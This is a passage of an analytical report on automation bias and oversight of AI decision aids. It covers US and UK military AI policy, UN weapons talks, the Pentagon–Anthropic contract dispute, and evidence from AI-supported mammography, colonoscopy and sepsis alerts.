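The strictest military rules on AI apply to weapons, not to software that advises people what to attack. In the United States, a new weapon that picks its own targets usually needs approval from several of the Pentagon's most senior officials. A planning system that proposes a thousand targets to human reviewers can enter service without those approvals. This difference makes sense only if the reviewers will catch the system's mistakes. The simulator experiments and the Patriot shootdowns are good reason to doubt that they will.

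### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

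The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when deciding to use force. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the Pentagon kept this phrase when it revised the 2012 directive, and the phrase has been central to the US position in UN talks.

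The Arms Control Association criticises both versions for not explaining what "appropriate levels" means. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a crew facing an incoming missile cannot deliberate as long as planners choosing buildings to attack next week. But an inspector cannot measure compliance with the phrase, as they could with Boardman and Butcher's five conditions for meaningful control. A developer could claim that a "warm body" at the console, which Hawley described in the Patriot programme, is enough to comply.

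The requirements for testing and design are more specific. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for input. The services must retest the weapon after changes and watch for new conditions that call for more testing. The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. A display that did this well might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown, which resulted from confusion about the system's mode.

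Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. Each approval involves two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Developers must repeat the process if they change the algorithms, mission or intended targets so much that the weapon no longer matches what the officials approved. This rule suits learned models, which developers may retrain often, but someone still has to decide when a change is large enough to require new approval.

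Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode that protects a base from ballistic missiles seems to fit this exemption, although the Patriot's record of failed supervision is among the best documented of any weapon. Such a battery must still meet the testing and interface requirements.

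Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 to 24 pages and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but imposed no major new limits on developers.

The directive's most important provision for decision aids excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If software built into a weapon shows the operator possible targets, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the design and testing duties apply. The directive appears not to cover a separate planning system, such as Maven, that does the same job. The missiles that hit the school in Minab were weapons, but the known error was in the information that planners used to choose the target.

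### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which concerns AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum, summarised in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

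In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the changes, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. A new chapter describes current practice as human-in-the-loop and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be on-the-loop control. It adds that the speed of future warfare and advances by adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

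Under the same doctrine, forces should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the new chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But a move to on-the-loop control would make the operator's job more like that of the 2003 Patriot crews.

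The doctrine also holds commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. This responsibility may make them more careful, but it gives them no extra time or information to check a recommendation.

### Responsible-AI guidelines and staffing

A 2021 Pentagon memo that covers decision aids set out six tenets of "responsible AI", which emphasise oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether AI projects were following the tenets. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions.

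Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are not binding because they come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

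The Pentagon office that promotes these standards is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan, 29 were incomplete in April. A council that lets different parts of the department share experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These delays also matter for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires developers of AI-enabled weapons to follow the same plan.

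### Engineering standards

Engineering standards deal with how people use equipment, so they can apply to a decision aid even if it cannot fire a weapon. MIL-STD-1472, the US military's design standard for human engineering, covers displays, controls, alarms and software interfaces. It has long required that operators be able to tell at once when a display or its circuitry has failed, because they might otherwise mistake a frozen radar picture for an empty sky. Suppliers must follow the standard when their contract cites it.

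This requirement applies Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. But it covers broken equipment, not a working screen that shows a building classification from seven years ago. A designer could apply the same principle to data by showing the date of the last check next to each target and making old records stand out.

The Pentagon's instruction on human-systems integration, DoD Instruction 5000.95 (2022), concerns management more than design. It requires the manager of an acquisition programme to plan for the people who will use and maintain the system, starting early and continuing throughout its life. According to the National Academies committee, this planning covers areas including staffing, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety, and protection and survivability. A manager who knows that inexperienced operators will use an aid should therefore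 plan longer training or a simpler interface, the opposite of what the Army did with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War.

ANSI/HFES 400, a 2021 standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, defines a scale of human readiness from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have only identified basic principles of human performance relevant to the system. To reach level 7, developers must test the design in its operational environment with representative users. At level 9, people use the finished system successfully in real operations while someone systematically monitors how well they and the system perform together. The standard is voluntary unless an agency or a contract adopts it.

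Software can be technically mature but score low on this scale. The National Academies committee described an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The developers discovered the obstacles only in the field. A targeting aid could likewise classify archived images accurately and still fail in a headquarters where analysts have a minute for each image and cannot see where its information came from.

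### What the National Academies found missing

The committee concluded in 2022 that developers of AI systems often did not follow good practice in human-systems integration. It found that developers seldom studied the setting in which people would use a system and had little guidance on testing how a person and an AI system perform together on cases beyond the system's abilities.

The difficulty arises partly because earlier engineering methods assumed that software behaves the same way every time. Engineers could specify what information an operator needed and then test whether the software provided it. A learned model may fail on data that looks only slightly different from its training examples, and its developers may not know in advance where this will happen. The operator must then also recognise when the model is working outside its limits. The committee recommended research on how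 to map those limits and how to state an acceptable level of uncertainty in a system's requirements.

The committee also wanted more attention paid to systems after they enter service. A model trained to find vehicles in images of one region may be less accurate when the military uses it in another, even though the software has not changed. The committee called this concept drift and found that the Pentagon had no system for checking for it periodically or telling operators how well a model suited their current problem. Its proposals included an AI maintenance workforce, similar to aircraft mechanics, to maintain the data, test accuracy and decide when a model needs retraining. GAO's finding that three of ten project officials did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored suggests that the problem persists.

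Another proposal was a repository where users and supervisors record strange or wrong behaviour by AI systems. It would help most with errors that somebody caught in time, such as the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship. Without it, the command that made the mistake may learn from it while analysts elsewhere repeat it.

The National Academies committee recommended training with simulated exercises that include unusual events and cases at the edge of the system's ability. Hawley wanted similar training for Patriot crews in place of rote drills. But the committee thought that considerable research was still needed on how to train people and AI systems together, and that keeping people aware of the situation during fast on-the-loop operations would require "new breakthroughs". The 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates this form of control, although the committee did not think anyone yet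 knew how to supervise it well.

The recommendations rest on expert judgement rather than trials, and they predate the wide use of chatbots. Chatbots have probably made the committee's concerns more pressing. A chatbot can answer almost any question, so nobody can list all its uses in advance, and its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year.

### British policy and the 2023 Political Declaration

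The UK's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). It binds the Ministry of Defence and covers AI across the ministry's work, including targeting and intelligence aids. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for that organisation's ethical use of AI. This gives a decision aid a named overseer, which it may lack under a policy limited to weapons. But JSP 936 is internal policy, so ministers can change it without an act of Parliament.

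British targeting practice also gives advisers different questions to answer. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a lawful strike on a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. The legal adviser could correctly find nothing wrong with it, and the policy adviser could still object that it would end the talks. Separate questions make the two reviews more independent, although both advisers still rely on the same file.

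The US-initiated Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) is broader in scope. Its principles apply to military AI in general, which the US government has described as including decision support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding. It is also one of the few instruments that refer to automation bias directly. Under the declaration, states should train people who use AI systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

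The experiments only partly support this advice. In Skitka's 2000 study, teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. An army could therefore fully carry out the declaration's training measure and still have analysts who overlook whatever the software does not flag. Reducing those omission errors probably requires changing how the work is done, such as having someone examine a sample of sites before seeing the software's assessment of them.

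European legislation does not fill the gap, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

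Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. It noted that a month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

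Even a strong treaty might not cover most decision aids. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, whereas Maven and Gospel propose targets to people who then decide. A treaty could affect such aids indirectly if it defined human control strictly enough to exclude hurried approvals. Without such a definition, a state could comply by having an officer press a button to approve each target.

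| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it cover an aid that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Department of Defense | Only if the aid is part of a weapon system |
| US joint targeting doctrine (2026) | US forces, as official guidance | Yes, when they use it for targeting |
| US responsible-AI memo (2021) | The Department of Defense, as guidance | Yes |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Suppliers whose contracts cite it | Yes |
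| DoD Instruction 5000.95 (2022) | Managers of US defence acquisition programmes | Yes, if the military acquires it through such a programme |
| ANSI/HFES 400 (2021) | Nobody, unless an agency or contract adopts it | Yes |
| JSP 936 (2024) | The UK Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nobody legally; endorsing states make a political commitment | Yes |
| UN mandate of November 2026 | Nobody yet, as the experts still have to write the instrument | Probably not |

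### Who sets the conditions of use

Because few binding rules govern decision aids, the contract between a military and its supplier matters more. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, disagreed about what such a contract may restrict. Claude was available on the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used it in the war with Iran. War on the Rocks reports that Claude ran within Maven.

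In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, the Pentagon declared that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that a supplier must allow any use the Pentagon considers lawful. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

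President Trump tried to end the use of Claude across the federal government. Hegseth moved to have Anthropic declared a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. Anthropic sued. Trump's June memorandum then made the government's position general policy. Mondaq reports that agencies must use contract clauses that prevent any company from blocking, disabling or materially modifying an AI system the agencies rely on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a pattern of acting against the memorandum's policies.

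The government can argue that elected leaders, Congress and the courts should decide how the country fights, and that a commander cannot depend on software its supplier might withdraw during a battle. A company's leaders are not accountable to anyone for national defence, and other companies might impose worse conditions. But a lawful use of a model can still be unreliable, and the developer may know more about the model's failures than the customer does. Aircraft makers similarly publish limits on speed and load, and no air force regards this as interference with its command.

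The comparison with aircraft fits only part of Anthropic's argument. A limit based on reliability should change as tests improve, while a ban on surveillance is a judgement about what a government should do. Customers have more reason to accept a supplier's authority on reliability.

Anthropic's two limits would have let the military use Claude to propose targets, provided that a person approved each strike. The Pentagon's standard of lawful use would also allow this. As reported, neither side's position in the dispute specifies how much time that person must have, what evidence they must see or how often they should find an error, which leaves a large gap in the rules for decision aids.

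### Speed and the value of approval

One argument for speed is that adversaries are also adopting AI. If an enemy can find and attack targets within minutes, a force that takes hours may lose its aircraft and launchers before it can use them. This argument is clearest for missile defence and applies less strongly to a mobile launcher that will soon move. According to the new targeting doctrine, AI could also improve checking by quickly comparing information from several sources. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review.

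War on the Rocks accepts that Western forces have to match their adversaries' capabilities but argues that this does not justify abandoning careful oversight. The essay's estimate of about 86 seconds per targeting decision, based on a thousand strikes in 24 hours, assumes that one team makes all the decisions one at a time. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. The time available for checking therefore depends on staffing as well as on the speed of the war, and a military that uses AI to shrink its targeting staff chooses to give up some of that time.

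The essay proposes a second AI system for oversight, which would act as a "red team" and challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could catch errors that tired reviewers miss, but the second system would need different evidence from the first. If both use the same outdated database, the second will confirm the first's mistake and make it look better supported.

False alarms could be an even bigger problem. If 2 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, and the red team flagged half of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones, it would raise about 51 alarms, of which only one would be genuine. Reviewers who had dismissed dozens of false alarms might dismiss the genuine one too. These rates are invented, and any military would need to measure the real ones before relying on such a system.

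The essay also acknowledges a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. An officer may carefully examine ten proposed targets and never learn that the system ranked a better or safer option eleventh. Her power to approve the proposals doesn't let her control how the software chose them.

Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony is expert opinion, but it agrees with the evidence from the Patriot shootdowns. Congress could ask for better proof of control than a record that somebody approved each strike. The Pentagon could plant known errors in realistic exercises and report what share the reviewers caught, how long they took and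 how many sound targets they rejected.

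## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Medical researchers have already planted wrong advice to count how often professionals catch it, a test the Pentagon could also use. In mammogram reading, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Yet in a Swedish randomised trial with nearly 106,000 women, screening with AI support found more cancers than screening without it. These results are compatible because the experiment measured the effect of wrong suggestions, while the trial measured the combined effect of the software's right and wrong output on a whole screening programme.

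### Radiologists who received wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. A BI-RADS category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis. Each image came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers simulated the system and controlled when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

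When the AI's advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who had worked for more than 15 years on average. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was, a commission error that leads to needless tests in a clinic.

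The experiment had no unaided readings, so the drop is the difference between readings with right advice and readings with wrong advice. Some of it reflects the help that right advice gave, so the harm from wrong advice compared with no advice is probably smaller than the drop. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the advice was wrong far more often than that of systems in clinical use and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

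*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, had nine readers examine 20 brain-scan cases with and without AI. In cases where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without the software but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group contributed only 30 such readings per condition, so the result does not prove that experts are immune to automation bias, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were clearly susceptible to it.

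Both experiments mainly concern wrong suggestions, but software can also mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the software. This is direct evidence of omission errors, although the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

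Changing a rating after seeing AI output is not always a sign of bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some radiology residents said they changed a rating because they had overlooked a finding until the AI highlighted it, while a similar number said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When residents became more or less confident without changing the rating, trust in the AI was the main reason. Residents use the software well when they look again at a highlighted spot, but they learn little about the image if they feel surer only because its output matches their rating.

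### The same readers with a more accurate aid

The table shows how much these errors would matter at the experiment's 30% error rate and at 5%. It applies the team-accuracy formula from the start of the report to the figures from Dratsch and colleagues.

| Radiologists | Correct when advice is right (p) | Correct when advice is wrong (q) | Team accuracy, 30% of advice wrong | Team accuracy, 5% of advice wrong |
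|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| Aid alone | n/a | n/a | 70.0% | 95.0% |

When the aid is wrong 30% of the time, only the very experienced radiologists are more accurate than the aid alone, by about one percentage point. When it is wrong 5% of the time, every group is more accurate than at the 30% error rate, but at least 14 points less accurate than the aid alone. Compared with the aid alone, the very experienced group would gain 2.3 points by correcting wrong advice and lose 16.8 points by rejecting correct advice.

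The formula counts any departure from the reference category as an error, including departures that would not affect the patient's care, so its result does not mean that a clinic should remove its radiologists.

The last column also assumes, improbably, that radiologists would behave the same way with a better aid. In the experiment, three suggestions in ten were wrong, so an attentive reader had some chance of noticing that the system was unreliable. With an error rate of 5%, there would be less chance of noticing. People in monitoring experiments caught fewer failures when an aid performed steadily, and radiologists might likewise check less and accept more. Their overall accuracy could then rise even though they caught a smaller share of the aid's errors.

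The rarity of cancer has a similar effect. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to study how radiologists respond to high prevalence. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that the radiologists detect, so a reader can work for a long time before meeting one that the software has missed. But a radiologist who may send a woman home with cancer has a stronger reason to look carefully than a participant in an experiment, so radiologists could be either more or less careful in ordinary screening than in an experiment.

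### How MASAI divides the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested AI support within Sweden's national screening programme from 2021 to 2022. In standard screening there, two radiologists read each examination, and the second can see the first's assessment. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the AI-supported group differed.

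Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The 0.8% of examinations that the software failed to score went through standard reading. Radiologists in either group could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, and they always decided whether to recall a woman. The software therefore determined how many radiologists initially read an examination but, unlike some forms of deferral, never cleared a woman by itself.

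The readers saw the risk score in their worklist and on the image monitor, so it could influence them from the beginning. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the readers examined the image without these marks before viewing it with them.

Lång and colleagues intended this influence, because they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. The approach works only if the score is accurate, and in the first 80,000 women it was very informative.

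| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers detected | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software flagged the 490 examinations with the highest scores (1.2% of the total) as extra high risk, and these contained more than half of all the cancers detected in the AI group. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, so they overruled the software's strongest warning in about 60% of these cases. This suggests that they were still using their own judgment.

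Low scores are harder to question. Most of the radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and at that pace a radiologist who read only examinations scored 1 to 7 would find about one cancer a year. Bainbridge's point about watching a display on which little happens applies here, even though the radiologist still opens every image.

### Cancers, false positives and interval cancers

The trial eventually enrolled 105,934 women, and the researchers excluded 19 of them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, and Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cancers detected. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), added interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening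 result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Invasive cancers among these | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers among these | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
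| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and produced only seven more false positives (recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer). It also cut the number of readings by 44%. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists. Assuming 50 examinations an hour, they estimated from the interim figures that the smaller workload would save one radiologist 4.6 months.

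The interim analysis had found 20% more cancers, a figure that later rose to 29%. *New study*, an article in Lund's student newspaper Lundagård, reports that Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, credited the rise to radiologists learning to work with the software, which had not changed. That may be right, but the rise could easily be chance, because the margin of error around the interim result ran from no difference to 50% more cancers.

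The interval-cancer result is reassuring but weaker than some descriptions suggest. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. They estimated 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its goal but did not establish a reduction, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reads "fewer missed cancer cases". There were also fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive.

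The cancer counts also raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which are found between screenings. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from any due to chance, the 65 extra cancers must be ones that would have surfaced later or might never have caused symptoms.

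The extra cancers found with AI could be mostly good news, since the purpose of screening is to find dangerous cancers a few years early. A 2026 expert panel took this view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But small size alone does not show that a cancer would have grown. If AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, the standard group should have more cancers than the AI group at the next screening round, and the gap should narrow. None of the three main MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

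MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists. Only those with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the results may not apply to less experienced readers and that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity.

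Results elsewhere depend on how a programme uses the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish programme, rose by 13% in a Spanish one and hardly changed in MASAI. It attributes such differences to the chosen risk threshold and the way programmes settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. The workload saving also depends mostly on how a programme uses the software, because sending fewer examinations to a second reader saves more time whether or not the programme misses more cancers.

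MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which is now outdated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer would therefore still go to a single reader, who would know that the software had not rated them high-risk.

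### Benefit to a programme and bias in its readers

A trial measures the net result, so it can show a benefit even if radiologists sometimes make errors by following the software. If the software marks 90 of 100 cancers, for example, radiologists might find 71% of the 100 without it. In the eye-tracking study, sensitivity for unmarked cancers fell to 39%, so radiologists using the software would find about four of the ten unmarked cancers instead of seven. If the marks raised detection of the other 90 from 71% to 80%, radiologists would find eight more of those. The total would rise from 71 to 76, and a trial would correctly report an improvement, even though radiologists would miss cancers in three women that they would have found without the software.

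Lång and colleagues concluded from the stable false-positive rate that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias. That rate can reveal some commission errors, such as needless recalls after a false mark, but not omission errors. The interval-cancer rate is better evidence of omissions, but it combines the effects of cancers the software helped radiologists find and cancers it led them to overlook. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare each radiologist's judgment before and after seeing the AI output, but the trial compared outcomes between groups of women.

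Standard double reading is also open to bias. In the Swedish programme, the second radiologist can see the first's decision and may defer to it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. For most examinations, MASAI replaced one of the two radiologists with software that may also influence the remaining reader. Its results show which arrangement worked better overall, but not that either left the reader's judgment independent.

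A programme can reduce the software's influence on radiologists by changing the order of work. In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the software's risk score exceeded a set limit, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement was superior to conventional reading. A missing software mark cannot lead the radiologists to overlook a spot, but the programme still has to pay for two readings of every examination. To save labour, MASAI made the readings less independent of the software.

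Experience with an accurate system may also change how people use it. Lång and colleagues warned that if studies showed AI-supported reading to be safe, radiologists could come to rely on it too much. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it, according to Lund University. A screening programme could check for over-reliance by placing known cancers with misleadingly low AI scores among ordinary examinations and recording how many the radiologists find. It would have to do this often enough to get a usable count, but rarely enough that radiologists did not start expecting tests.

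### Colonoscopy without AI after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and marks possible growths, and the endoscopist can check each mark immediately. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

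Sánchez reviews two randomised trials in which AI software helped doctors find adenomas during colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the additional adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed or died of bowel cancer.

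Hospitals will use an aid more often the better it works, which will give endoscopists less practice without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of deskilling at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced detection software. They compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and in the three months after.

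| Examinations without AI | Before AI was introduced | After AI was introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of its earlier level. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. If adenomas were equally common in both groups of patients, endoscopists would have found at least one in about 39 more of the 648 later examinations at the earlier detection rate.

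That condition may not hold, because nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI. Sánchez points out that the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and that detection may already have been falling or may vary with the season. Three months on each side is too short to rule out an existing decline or a seasonal effect. Changes in how the centres were organised could also matter, for instance if a fuller schedule left less time for each examination. Comparing these centres with similar ones that had not introduced AI would have removed some of these doubts.

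Even if the software caused the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. A clear reminder that the software was off might change that habit, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

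Sánchez's search, last updated on 20 August 2026, found no other study that directly measured unaided performance after routine use of AI, so the Polish result is an early warning from a single study. He chose the studies alone and did not aim for complete coverage, so he may have missed a relevant study.

A fall in detection when the AI is off would not by itself be a reason to stop using the software. If AI raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, the smaller of the two trial gains, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, a centre's overall detection rate rises once it uses AI in more than 40% of its examinations. This assumes that the gain does not shrink. If endoscopists also search less carefully with the software on, they will find fewer of the adenomas that it fails to mark, and the trials, which measured its immediate effect, would overstate the long-run benefit.

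The MASAI outcomes did not include how well radiologists read without AI afterwards. Deskilling could take longer to appear in breast screening, because radiologists still examine every mammogram and first view high-risk ones without the AI's marks. Training new radiologists may be harder. The trial let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone, and they had trained before AI support was introduced. Hospitals that adopt the same rule will need to give trainees enough unaided practice to reach that standard, including practice on cancers, which the software now concentrates in a small share of examinations.

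## Sepsis alerts and treatment advice in hospitals

A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else, unlike a mammogram, which a radiologist opens when ready to read it. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Patients need treatment early, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

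Sepsis software uses the hospital's electronic records to score every patient's risk, often every 15 minutes. If a score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerts a clinician, who examines the patient and decides whether to order tests or start treatment.

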